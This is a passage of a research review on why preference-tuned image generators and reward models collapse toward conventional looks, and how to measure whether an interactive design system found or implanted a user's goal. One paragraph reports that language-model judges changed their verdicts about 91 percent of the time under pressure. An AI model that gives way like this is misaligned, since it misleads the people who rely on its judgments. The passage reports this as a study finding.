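The study used 300 captions of ordinary photographs. Each was paired with two to four visual qualities, and a language model rewrote the caption to ask for conventionally bad versions of those qualities. Ten image generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The same language model judged which picture followed the rewritten caption better, and its verdicts agreed well with people's (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

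DanceFlux, a version of the image generator Flux Dev tuned further for general appeal, performed worst. About 64 percent of the time, the picture it made from the rewritten caption was no closer to the request than the one it made from the plain caption.

Guo and colleagues also scored both pictures with HPSv3, the reward model that PAMELA narrowly beat. A large fall in score is a good sign here, because it means the generator abandoned the conventional look.

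| Generator | Tuning | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for DanceFlux | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | General appeal | 1.1 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next row | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned with PickScore | General appeal | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 9.4 |

Tuning harmed some models more than others. The version of Stable Diffusion tuned with PickScore, another reward model, made prettier pictures than it did before tuning, and the judge found no significant drop in how often it followed the rewritten captions. Flux Krea's developers also tuned it to a preference, but it still did best in its family, perhaps because the preference was their own and they tuned it lightly.

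The reward models varied even more. Given the rewritten caption and both pictures, HPSv3 gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the caption only 38 percent of the time. CLIP and BLIP, which match pictures to text and weren't trained on preferences, did so 91 and 97 percent of the time. Several reward models are built on CLIP or BLIP, so difficulty understanding the captions can't explain the failure. But PickScore reached 85 percent, as high as the language model GPT-5, so a model trained on preferences can still usually pick the picture that fits the request.

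HPSv3's training data may explain some of its poor results. Its developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80 percent of the time, and kept only pairs of images on which the annotators agreed almost completely. If half the annotators had preferred a poster with wobbly letters and half had preferred the other image, the developers would have discarded the pair.

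Another of Guo's tests resembles the case of the café owner who picked the worn poster. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate flaws such as grain, blur or extreme exposure. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the flaws. HPSv3 then scored both against a caption that asked for the flaws. On a scale of roughly 0 to 15, it scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher when the caption asked for the marks of old film. A system that sorted the owner's drafts by HPSv3 would probably put the worn ones last, even if she had been able to ask for them in words.

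The results for emotions were similar. Given a prompt for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version of a portrait higher than a happy one only 19 percent of the time. DanceFlux generated happy faces when prompted but mostly failed to generate angry, frightened and sad ones.

Some of this bias comes from the people who supply the judgments. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank portraits in sets of four and let them believe that AI had made every portrait, although two in each set were photographs of real people. Of those two, participants tended to rank higher the one whose face they found more attractive, even when told to judge image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

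Optimising a picture for such judgments can reverse a plain request. The researchers gave a generator called PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its starting noise to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1, an earlier version of HPSv3. As the score rose, the faces' average attractiveness, which another model estimated on a scale from 0 to 1, increased from 0.15 to 0.87. MultiBO's tests and the PAMELA study had already found that optimising for general scores makes pictures worse for particular people.

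### When the average is a good guess

Developers can reply that a model has to produce some image even when the request is vague, and that a look most people enjoy will disappoint the fewest users. Someone who types "a dog in a park" probably wants a sharp, pleasant picture and would be annoyed by a grainy one. On this view, many of the unconventional looks in Guo's tests are technical flaws that few users want.

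Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default, but they object that some systems keep doing so after the user has asked for something else. They point out that Nano Banana and GPT-Image make both conventional and unconventional pictures well, so following unusual requests doesn't have to make conventional pictures worse. That seems right, and it makes overriding an explicit request hard to defend.

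The café owner is a harder case because she never asked for anything unusual. She typed "warm and inviting" because she had no better words, but someone who would be happy with any pleasant poster might type the same prompt. The average look is a sensible first draft for both of them. However, a user who has rejected several such drafts is much more likely to have something particular in mind, so the same default can be a bad guess in later rounds.

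An average can also be nobody's favourite, like the bland poster that won when people's choices were pooled. The defence works best for qualities people largely agree on, such as readable lettering.

### Many drafts, few ideas

A generator that produces conventional posters could still produce a wide range of them. Variety matters to someone who can recognise what she wants but can't describe it, because she depends on the system to show it to her.

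Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters reduce this variety by favouring what is typical. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had marked as equally correct, and measured how likely each answer was according to a base model, a language model before any training on human judgments. Raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful. The researchers describe a rating as

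rating = true quality + α × log(base probability),

and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this may not be bias, since familiar wording can be easier to follow and therefore more helpful.

Training on such ratings makes typical answers more common. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and β is the strength of that limit. If several answers are equally good, their probabilities after ideal training are proportional to

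(base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which favours whatever was already common. Zhang and colleagues studied text, but the arithmetic would be the same for a system that proposes poster styles. Suppose α is twice β, so γ is 3, and the base model proposes four equally good styles at these rates:

| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
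| Clean modern | 49% | 78% |
| Worn print | 29% | 16% |
| Hand-drawn | 20% | 5% |
| Photo collage | 2% | 0.005% |

The base model would have an 87 percent chance of proposing at least one collage in a hundred drafts. After training, that chance would be about half a percent, even though nobody rated collages as worse.

Narrowing on this scale isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models, on some data, are more varied than the people they are supposed to imitate. Defaults can also sometimes be traced to specific training data. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training.

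Asking a second model may not help much if different models have similar habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They converted the answers into lists of numbers and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. For 79 percent of the requests, the average similarity between one model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising".

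*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. Pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

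The critics also found plenty of repetition. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers included a river. But time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Neither team had a sound sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected most of the answers came from language models. So models clearly repeat themselves, but it isn't clear that they do so more than a similar number of people would.

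Pictures can drift towards stock scenes too. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture, another describe it, and the first draw a new picture from the description, repeating this a hundred times. One sequence began with a prime minister studying documents about a peace deal, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The researchers sorted the final pictures from 700 sequences into just twelve groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and cities at night. Making the descriptions more random didn't prevent the drift.

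The twelve groups cover more variety than their number suggests, because the sorting method puts every picture into some group and several groups are broad, such as "sports and action imagery". The models were also small and are now old, and no user was there to reject an unwanted image, such as a lighthouse. Still, the study gives reason for caution about any system that turns a picture into words and back. The choice of describing model explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, compared with 0.2 percent for the choice of image generator. If the owner uploads her railway poster and a language model reduces it to a description, the description may leave out what was unusual about the poster before the generator draws anything.

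Models can also default to asking every user the same questions. In a test reported in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), one trained system asked eight simulated users the same three questions in the same order, although the users, who included a violin maker, a doctor and an artist, each had different preferences.

### A laboratory describes its own house style

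Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) that a language model asked for a web page without further guidance will almost always use the typeface Inter, a purple gradient on white and very little animation. It attributes this to training data full of safe, inoffensive designs. Telling the model to avoid such choices improved the pages, but the model could then fall back on another common choice, such as the typeface Space Grotesk.

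A later model had different defaults. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* lists cream backgrounds, elegant serif typefaces such as Playfair, italicized words and a terracotta accent. The 2025 article had recommended Playfair Display as a way to escape generic design, so a typeface suggested as a remedy can become a later model's default. Telling the model not to use cream tended to move it to another fixed palette. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* mentions design defaults for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 but not in its summaries for newer models. The habit may have faded, or other changes may have mattered more to developers.

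Anthropic gives no figures for these observations of its own products, but it had little reason to invent a weakness. The observations also show why the café owner might not notice a default. Anthropic says the cream and terracotta look suits hospitality, so it would make her a good poster, though the model might give the café across the street the same look.

### Settling for what is on the screen

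The third way a default can replace a goal is for the user to accept the default. She may settle for the cream poster because she is tired, while still wanting something else. Or she may come to like it, in which case her goal has changed. A record of her clicks would look the same in both cases.

Most of the experiments measure what people produce. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes two from 2024. Doshi and Hauser found that AI help could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, produced less varied content. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites evidence that groups produce more uniform ideas.

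Writers may each have met their own goals even though their stories became more alike. Each may have preferred the suggestion to her first idea, and the ratings suggest that many of the stories were better for it. The loss of variety appears only when someone compares the stories. But if people began with different ideas and finished with similar ones, the suggestions must have displaced some of their original ideas. That may have happened to the writers of wedding vows in Baumler's experiment, who felt well represented by drafts that had stayed close to the AI's style.

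Evidence that pictures change a person's later standards is harder to find. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) comes closest. It reports that AI-generated faces, which people found more attractive than real ones, could change how people then judged real faces. Conventionally retouched photographs did not have the same effect, but they also differed from the AI faces in attractiveness, and that difference may explain the result better than the use of AI does. Judging strangers' faces is also quite different from deciding what your own poster should look like. Hintze and colleagues also cite research in which recommendations gradually moved users' preferences towards mainstream choices.

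Guo and colleagues use "reversed alignment" for the possibility that a model tuned to collective taste ends up changing its users' taste to match. They raise this as a concern but have not measured it, since they tested only generators and reward models. The choice-blindness experiments at Lund make it plausible, because people who believed they had chosen a face often later preferred it.

### Styles that cannot win

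A system can rule out a style without anyone deciding to. The worked example listed three poster styles and left out the photo collage, which in effect gave it a starting probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so the collage would stay at zero no matter what the owner chose or how many times.

A small starting probability is enough to avoid this. Suppose the collage starts at 1 percent, and each choice the owner makes is nine times as likely if she wants a collage as if she wants anything else. The probability of a collage rises to 8 percent after one choice, 45 percent after two and 88 percent after three.

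But she can make such choices only if the system shows her a collage or something like one. Suppose it shows her only clean and worn posters, and people who want collages choose between those much as everyone else does. Her choices then barely change the 1 percent probability that she wants a collage, and the system keeps that possibility without ever testing it.

A system that can only show users a generator's proposals can therefore leave some designs with almost no chance of appearing, even if its model of the user allows that the user might want them. In the earlier example, training reduced collages from one draft in fifty to about one in 19,000, so a user clicking through four posters at a time is very unlikely to see one.

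### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to vary the first slate. Suppose the most common poster style would satisfy 60 percent of café owners, and three others would satisfy another 15, 10 and 5 percent. Four versions of the common style can satisfy at most 60 percent of owners, while one poster in each style could satisfy 90 percent. But the majority then get one poster in their style instead of four and have to look past three they don't want. A varied slate also makes more work, with no benefit, for owners who really have no preference.

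To get more varied answers from a model, Zhang and colleagues ask for several at once, each with its probability, and sometimes request only answers with a probability below 10 percent. In creative writing, this increased measured diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time, and human ratings improved by 25.7 percent. Asking for too many answers at once lowered their quality. The probabilities may not be what helps, though. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers together without probabilities.

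Answers can also become more varied in wording while repeating the same few ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The answers became much more varied on numerical measures, and among those that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

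Anthropic recommends having the model propose four distinct visual directions before it builds anything, each with colours, a typeface and a one-line reason, and letting the user pick. It reports that this works reliably with Opus 4.8 but gives no measurements. The café owner would need to see the directions as pictures, since colour codes and typeface names would mean little to her. An image generator tuned for general appeal might then give all four the same polished look despite their different instructions.

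A "none of these" button helps a system detect that a user wants a style nobody thought to include, provided the system keeps some probability for "something else". Suppose that probability is 1 percent, and an owner presses the button 90 percent of the time if she wants something else but only 5 percent of the time if one of the styles on offer would suit her. One press raises the probability to 15 percent, and a second raises it to 77 percent. Without the button, she would have had to choose the least bad poster in each round, and the system would have counted her choices as evidence that she wanted that style.

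Pressing the button rules out the current options but doesn't show what the owner wants instead. She has used a round without learning anything new about her poster. The system should respond with something quite different, because another set of near-copies would suggest to her that the button does nothing. She may not press it at all. APE's users rarely chose "Other", though a single click would be easier than typing an answer.

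Marking the model's additions, as MAIA did in its written briefs, helps users notice defaults they might otherwise miss. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, a commentary on the instructions behind Anthropic's design tool, quotes a related rule that the model must ask the user before adding sections or text to improve a design. Both approaches take up the user's time and interrupt their work, and with MAIA they did not reliably improve how well the brief matched the client's vision.

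Labels also work better for a written brief than for a picture. The owner could easily check a note saying that the generator had added a coffee cup. But the generator also chose the lighting, the letter spacing, the grain of the table and many other details, and a full list would be useless to her. It would be more practical to label only the additions that change the poster most, though this would still miss any quality that has no name.

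The last remedy is to show rough drafts first, so that the owner doesn't choose a poster just because it looks finished. Mannering's portraits give some support to this worry, since an appealing feature swayed people even when they were supposed to judge something else. Changing the instructions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Asking the owner "Which is closer to what you want?" may therefore work a little better than "Which do you like?", and it takes no extra effort from her. Developers can also correct a reward model directly. In one of Mannering's tests, an adjustment reduced the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09, but this kind of correction works only for a bias that someone has already identified and can measure.

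A more serious drawback of rough drafts is that they can leave out the quality a user would recognise but can't describe. A pencil sketch, for example, doesn't show the slightly blurred ink of an old railway poster. Sketches are safer for deciding on a layout, where the finish matters less. For colour and texture, the system could show posters that are all finished to about the same degree. These take longer to generate, but they keep the user from choosing a draft only because it is more polished.

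## How can success be measured when the goal was never stated?

Suppose the café owner accepts a poster after six rounds. She couldn't have written a full specification at the start, so researchers can't check the poster against one. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as her rating of the poster, how well a model predicts her choices, or whether she still likes the poster a month later. All of these can look good even when the system has failed her, and the failure is hardest to detect when the system gave her a new goal instead of finding the one she had.

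### Closeness to a target image

The most exact method is to give people a target image and measure how close they get to it. Everyone can see the goal, so researchers can compare several systems on the same task. The MultiBO tests and some of the APE tests worked this way.

But a target image settles every detail in advance. If the system asks about the border or the grain of the paper, the participant can look at the target and answer. The café owner hasn't decided those details. Giving her a finished poster to aim for would remove the hard part of her task, which is working out what she wants. Her score would also fall if a draft gave her a better idea and she followed it, as the architecture student Petra did, because she would be moving away from the target.

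Wen and colleagues make the same assumption without using a picture. They define success as how well an image fits the user's latent intent, which they write as θ* and treat as fixed while APE asks its questions. But they also suggest that the questions help people form their intent. If so, part of θ* doesn't exist at the start, and the only complete goal to measure against is one the system helped shape.

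Target images are still useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether a system can produce a certain look, and whether a person who knows exactly what she wants can communicate it to the system.

### What users report

Most studies ask users how well the result matches what they wanted, and nobody else is in a better position to answer. However, a user can only compare the result with her goal at the time she answers. If she first liked worn, rough posters and seeing six rounds of clean ones changed her mind, she can truthfully say that the clean poster is what she wants.

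Asking for her reasons wouldn't help much, because people readily explain choices they didn't make. In Wu's experiment, one participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Some studies also measure whether the result feels like the user's own work. That matters for wedding vows, but less for a poster, since a client can get exactly what she wanted from a designer without feeling that she made it. People can also feel well represented by text that is still close to the AI's style, as Baumler's writers did. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* used a more demanding measure. Writers edited an AI paragraph to reflect their opinion, then had to choose between it and a paragraph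 of their own to explain that opinion to someone. But a writer may choose the AI's paragraph because it is clearer, rather than because it feels like their own work.

Researchers can count rounds, clicks or minutes instead of relying on self-reports, but lower counts are an advantage only if the results are equally good. A session might end after one round because the system guessed the user's goal perfectly, or because the user was busy and accepted the first draft. It also helps to record whether users stopped because they were satisfied or because they gave up, since either can happen after the same number of rounds.

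### How consistently people repeat their judgments

Another measure is how often a model correctly predicts choices it wasn't given. PAMELA did this for 66 percent of pairs, which may be better than it sounds, because a model can't be expected to predict people's choices much better than people can repeat them.

How often people repeat a choice depends heavily on the task. *Common Visual Preference for Curved Contours in Humans and Great Apes* (Munar, Gómez-Puerto and colleagues, 2015) showed students pairs of photographs of objects twice in one session, swapping their left and right positions the second time. Students picked the same photograph about 61 percent of the time when the pair appeared for 80 milliseconds, and 69 to 77 percent of the time when viewing time was unlimited. The instructions deliberately avoided words such as "like" and "prefer", so some students may not have been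 choosing by taste.

Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett (2018), in *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, found more consistency. They asked students which of two abstract paintings was more beautiful, then asked again after six other choices. Students reversed only about 10 percent of their choices, although the researchers had picked pairs that split opinion almost evenly.

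In some sessions, Belchev and colleagues used the six choices in between to push students to reverse their choice. They paired the painting a student had chosen with more beautiful ones, and the rejected painting with uglier ones. Reversals rose to between 14 and 17 percent. A series of comparisons can therefore slightly change the preferences it is meant to measure.

Memory may explain much of the consistency. Students who correctly remembered their first choice reversed it 6 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who misremembered it. But the researchers tested memory at the end, so some students who had changed their minds may have assumed they had always preferred the second painting.

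Memory is probably not the whole explanation. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) describes earlier studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease judged many kinds of pictures about as consistently as healthy people of the same age, despite remembering the pictures much less well.

In one study, 76 people aged 3 to 99 ranked sets of eight pictures and ranked them again two weeks later. Undergraduates were the most consistent group, but they still moved each picture by an average of about 1.1 places, compared with about 2.6 for random rankings. Children under seven and elderly people were less consistent.

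People's ratings of images are also only partly stable. *Beautiful secrets* (2022), on using taste in images as a password, reports average correlations between a person's first and second ratings of 0.67 for abstract images and 0.71 for real-world ones. In another study it describes, the median correlation was 0.60, but individuals ranged from −0.09 to 0.90. Those participants saw the images for half a second the first time and ten seconds the second, which may have lowered the agreement. Specialised judgments can be even less stable. *Comparison Between the Likert Scale and the Visual Analog Scale* reports that raters judging the appearance of faces after cleft lip surgery showed only slight to fair agreement with their own judgments from two weeks earlier.

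People are much more consistent in their broad leanings than in single judgments. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) took a collection of artwork ratings from 555 people, split the artworks into halves, and calculated how much each person preferred abstract to figurative art in each half. The two results correlated at 0.96. This shows that a model could learn the leaning reliably from many unreliable ratings, but not that the leaning would last for months.

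### The ceiling on prediction

Suppose the owner judges the same pairs of posters twice and makes the same choice 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that she has a lasting preference in each pair, and that each choice has the same chance, e, of going against it. If her errors on the two occasions are independent, she repeats a choice when both answers are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8.

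This gives an e of about 0.11, so even a perfect model of her lasting preferences would correctly predict only about 89 percent of her choices.

The assumption that errors are equally likely on every pair is generous. Suppose instead that she is certain about 60 percent of the pairs and picks at random on the rest. She will still repeat 80 percent of her choices, because she repeats all the certain ones and half the random ones. But now even a perfect model can predict only 80 percent. As long as her errors are independent, the ceiling lies somewhere between these two cases:

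| How often she repeats a choice | Ceiling if errors are equally likely on every pair | Ceiling if she is certain of some pairs and guesses on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 73% | 61% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

If she remembers her earlier answers and repeats them to be consistent, her errors aren't independent and the true ceiling is lower. If her preferences changed between the two sessions, a model could predict her choices within one session better than the table suggests.

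The correlation between a rater's repeated ratings can also give a rough ceiling on a model's accuracy. If her preferences and errors both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.7 means that she would put about 75 percent of random pairs in the same order twice, and a perfect model would predict her order about 82 percent of the time. If PAMELA's raters were that consistent, its 66 percent would be about halfway between guessing and that ceiling. To find the real ceiling, researchers would need the same raters to judge some of the pictures again.

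A model can also predict choices well and still be a poor guide to what to make. Wu trained reward models on people's choices between AI-written answers after reversing some of the choices. With about 16 percent reversed, the smaller model's average score gap between better and worse answers had halved. Yet with 30 percent reversed, it still ranked more than 61 percent of test pairs correctly, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. With half reversed, the data contained no information about preferences, and picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. The top score still rose as the model had more answers to pick from, which made the search look successful.

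The test pairs also matter. If they show only pale posters, a model could predict every choice without revealing that the owner would have preferred a collage.

### Blind choices and later satisfaction

In a blind choice, users pick between results without knowing how each was made. If a poster's owner prefers the version from her session to the system's default, the session has probably improved the poster, but the improvement might please anyone. Comparing her version with one that another owner reached from the same request can help show whether it suits her in particular. In PAMELA's user study, pictures made for the viewer should beat those made for someone else only 54 percent of the time.

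The other owner must have started from the same request, because a café owner will naturally prefer a café poster to one for a sushi bar. She may also recognise her own poster and choose it for that reason.

As another check, Maerten and colleagues ran PAMELA's picture search twice for each of several users and got similar styles both times. This shows that PAMELA's scores pushed each user's searches in a consistent direction, but not that the users themselves would have chosen similar styles twice, since they made no choices during either search.

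Asking people again weeks later can reveal regret they didn't feel at first, as in the poster experiment. But if the owner is satisfied at that point, the system could have either found her goal or permanently changed it. Her satisfaction may also depend on whether customers compliment the poster.

It is unclear how long a delay should be. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) repeated the choice-blindness experiment with faces and added a follow-up. The 25 people who completed both parts rated every face soon after choosing. On a standardised scale, they rated the face they had originally chosen 0.91 points above the rejected one when they had explained their real choice, but only 0.38 points above it after a swap. About 16 days later, these gaps were 0.58 and 0.55, so the effect of the swaps had disappeared.

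In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012) found a more lasting change. People chose between odours they had rated about equally, and their liking had shifted both immediately afterwards and a week later. Unlike Taya's swaps, these were people's real choices, so some of the shift may reflect preferences that the first ratings had missed. Still, waiting a week or two doesn't guarantee that the session's effects have worn off.

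### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow, so many researchers use simulated users. A user simulator built on a language model may share assumptions with the system it is testing. Suppose both models put the share of café owners who want a painted poster at 70 percent, when the true share is 30 percent. A system that assumes "painted" without asking will be right for 70 percent of simulated owners but only 30 percent of real ones. Giving the simulator a target image limits this problem, because it can base its answers on the image. But where the image doesn't settle a question, the simulator may still answer from the assumptions it shares with the system.

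PASTA has a related problem. Nabati and colleagues assume that simulated users always choose according to their preferences, although they acknowledge that position and earlier rounds can influence real choices. They trained PASTA on satisfaction scores from this user model, then used the same model to score PASTA's sessions with real people. The scores rose from round to round, which shows that PASTA learned to get high scores from the user model but is weak evidence that it satisfied the people. The direct comparisons by human raters are much more informative.

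Several studies have compared simulated users with real ones, mostly on practical tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of AI agents that handle users' requests. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with the simulators than with people, and the simulators gave more positive feedback.

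In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the language model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

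Simulators can do better with information about the people they represent. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with an AI on mathematics or on writing a document. When simulators had profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of the AI correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings on both tasks. That could be enough for a first comparison of several assistants. But a profile can include only what someone knows about the user, and the café owner's main difficulty is that she can't describe what she wants.

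A poor simulator can also affect the product if developers use it for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most such training relies on language models playing the user, even though earlier studies found these simulated users unrealistically predictable and cooperative. An assistant trained this way may get little practice with someone who says "not right yet" and can't explain why. In Gröner and Chiou's comparison, which is closer to matters of taste, one method helped simulated users but gave real users no clear benefit.

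### Automatic judges

Researchers can also have a model judge the finished pictures. Maerten and colleagues compared several automatic scores with individual people's ratings. LAION-Aesthetics, which is meant to measure beauty, was higher for the image a person preferred in only 51 percent of pairs, which is about chance. The other scores matched people's preferences in 58 to 60 percent of pairs, except for HPSv3, which came close to PAMELA.

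Language models that can read images have different weaknesses. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026) compared how people and models judge qualities such as style, composition and anatomy. People's judgments of these qualities were much more closely related to one another than the models' were. People also found each quality easy to judge when only that quality varied, whereas models had much more trouble with some, including anatomy.

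How researchers question a judge can also matter. Wu tested fifteen language models on pairs of written answers. When told calmly that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, nine of them almost always noticed. But when Wu explicitly pressured thirteen of the models to change a choice, the typical model gave in about 91 percent of the time. A question that hints at the hoped-for answer is a poor test of any judge, though these models are now old and newer ones may resist better.

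Even a better judge could only check the poster against the owner's written request. It would need evidence from her to judge whether the poster feels like her café.

### Did the system find the goal or implant it?

The available measures deal very differently with an owner who settled for the system's default and one who came to want it:

| Measure | She settled for the default | She came to want the default |
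|---|---|---|
| Rounds and effort | Looks like success | Looks like success |
| Her rating of the match | May be low, if she is frank | Looks like success |
| Prediction of her choices | Her choices may be erratic | Looks like success |
| Blind choice straight afterwards | Probably reveals the problem | Looks like success |
| Satisfaction weeks later | Probably reveals the problem | Looks like success, unless the change wears off |

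If she came to want the default, the important question is whether a different default would have led her to want something else. One session can't answer that, but having the same person design a poster from different starting points could, if the starting points are a system's defaults. Researchers could build two versions of a system that differ only in their defaults, one pale and tidy, the other worn and crowded. The experiment would then run as follows:

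1. Each participant needs a poster for a real purpose and makes one with a version assigned at random.
2. A few weeks later, each chooses blind between unfamiliar posters in the two styles. Each also compares their own result with the default and with another person's result from the same request.
3. Everyone makes the poster again, half with the other version and half with the same one.
4. After another few weeks, they compare their two results blind.

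The people who use the same version twice show how much results vary when the default stays the same. Suppose independent judges score every poster from 0 (pale and tidy) to 10 (worn and crowded), and the two defaults score 2 and 9. If an owner's two posters score 6 and 7, they differ by 1 point, which is 14 percent of the 7-point difference between the defaults. If another owner's posters score 3 and 8, they differ by 5 points, or 71 percent. If people who repeat the task with the same version typically produce posters 1 point apart, the first owner shows no sign that the default affected her.

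| What the system did | Results with different defaults | Blind choices weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Found an existing goal | As similar as two results with the same default | People like their own results best, and the version they used first has no effect on the style they prefer |
| Got people to settle | Each result is close to its default | People often reject their own result and show no lasting preference for its style |
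| Implanted a goal | The first result is close to its default, and the second may resemble the first | People prefer the style of the version they used first |
| Helped people work out a goal | Results differ, but each also has features that come from the person | People prefer their own results to the defaults and to other people's, and may be happy with both |

An implanted goal may be hard to tell from one the person worked out, because both can show traces of the default. Comparing the person's result with other people's helps distinguish them. If she likes someone else's pale poster as much as her own, she probably took little from the session except a liking for pale posters. If she clearly prefers hers, the default may have been a starting point for her own ideas, as Petra's first plan was.

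### What could distort the test

The results might differ only because the two versions can't make the same things. If the pale version can't produce rough paper, people with the same goal will end up with different posters. Researchers could check this by giving other participants target images in both styles and seeing whether they can match them using each version.

In the second session, people may also remember their first poster and try to make it again. The cleanest evidence of implanting is therefore the blind choice before that session, when each person has used only one version. One style may be more attractive, so researchers should compare the two groups' choices rather than look at which style is chosen more often overall.

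Choosing a poster may also make people like it more, whatever the default. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains how researchers can test for this and avoid Chen and Risen's objection by having people choose without knowing what the options are, so that the choice can't reflect what they already liked. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people chose blindly between two faces they had liked equally, and afterwards rated the chosen face higher. But *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* found no such change with landscapes. Assigning the default at random avoids Chen and Risen's objection in the same way. Using unfamiliar posters in the blind choice keeps people from favouring a poster just because they once chose it.

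### The closest existing studies

The closest thing to this test is *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness* (Ibáñez-Berganza, Amico and Loreto, 2019), in which 95 people reshaped a portrait by repeatedly choosing the better of two versions. A program bred new versions from their choices, much as Dawkins's did, and each person made about 280 choices. Six people did this six times, starting from different random sets of faces. In 79 percent of comparisons, two faces shaped by the same person were more similar than two shaped by different people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

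This suggests that people were moving towards roughly the same result from different starting points, which supports the idea that they already had a goal. But a random start has a much weaker influence than a default, because it varies the first faces in all directions, whereas an image generator can keep pulling towards the same look in every round.

The 95 people also repeated the task with a different portrait, which is more like changing the default. Four of the eleven distances between facial features showed no detectable difference between the two portraits, while others clearly changed. But the researchers compared the portraits only across the whole group, so the result doesn't show whether each person returned to their own preferred proportions. They also didn't report a blind choice after a delay.

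Simple goals can be very stable. In *What Is an Attractive Body?*, thirty people adjusted a three-dimensional figure to their ideal body shape and did it again the next day. The body mass indexes of the two figures correlated at 0.99. But body mass index is a single measure of size, and a poster has many more features that a person could change her mind about.

*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) provides a mathematical benchmark for testing whether the starting point affects the result. In one experiment, people moved sliders to make a colour look more like "lavender" or "lemon", each continuing from where the previous person had stopped. The method assumes that each possible colour z has a fixed score ℓ(z). After enough steps, the chance of ending at z should be proportional to exp(γℓ(z)), whatever the starting colour. A higher γ means less noise in people's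 choices. If different defaults still lead to different results however long people continue, either the scores are changing or the system can't reach some designs. But if a person has two very different favourites, moving from one to the other can take so long that her goal seems to depend on where she started.

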